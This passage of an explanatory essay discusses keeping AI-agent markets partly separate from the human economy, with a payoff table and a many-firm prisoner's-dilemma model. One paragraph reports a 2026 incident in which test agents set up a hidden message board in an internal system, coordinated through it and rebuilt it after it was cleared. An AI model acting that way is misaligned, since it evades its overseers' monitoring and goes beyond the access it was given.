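Another way to limit damage is to keep AI agents' markets partly separate from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term *permeability* for how much events in one economy can affect the other. Their main warning comes from the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to people's savings and jobs if the two economies were closely connected.

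Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, with rules and some human oversight when it is exchanged for ordinary money. They also suggest that high-risk sectors might first test agents in a sealed market. But they reject complete separation, because an agent economy that cannot affect the human one would be useless.

Suppose unrestricted trade between people and an agent economy creates gains of 20 a year, but a crash would cost people 300. Limits on trade would reduce the gains to 16 and the cost of a crash to 100.

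| Yearly chance of a crash | Fully open | Limited exchange | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| **10%** | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| **20%** | −40 | −4 | 0 |

With these numbers, full openness is best if the chance of a crash is below 2% a year, limits on exchange are best between 2% and 16%, and closure is best above 16%. The hard part for a real designer is estimating that chance in an economy with little history.

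A boundary may also fail. The OpenAI agents in the 2026 incident coordinated through a message board they had set up in an internal software system. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse to hack, so normal deployments should be safer. But a boundary that agents can cross still prevents some trade, and it doesn't fully protect against them.

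No single firm can decide how open the agent economy is. Suppose 100 firms can each connect their agents to the human economy. Each connection earns its owner 0.2 a year and adds 0.3 a year to the expected loss from a crash, which all 100 firms share equally. The owner's share of that added loss is only 0.003, so every firm connects. Each firm then earns 0.2 but bears an expected loss of 0.3, which leaves it 0.1 a year worse off on average. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and the firms would need a binding agreement or a regulator to keep the boundary between the two economies in place.
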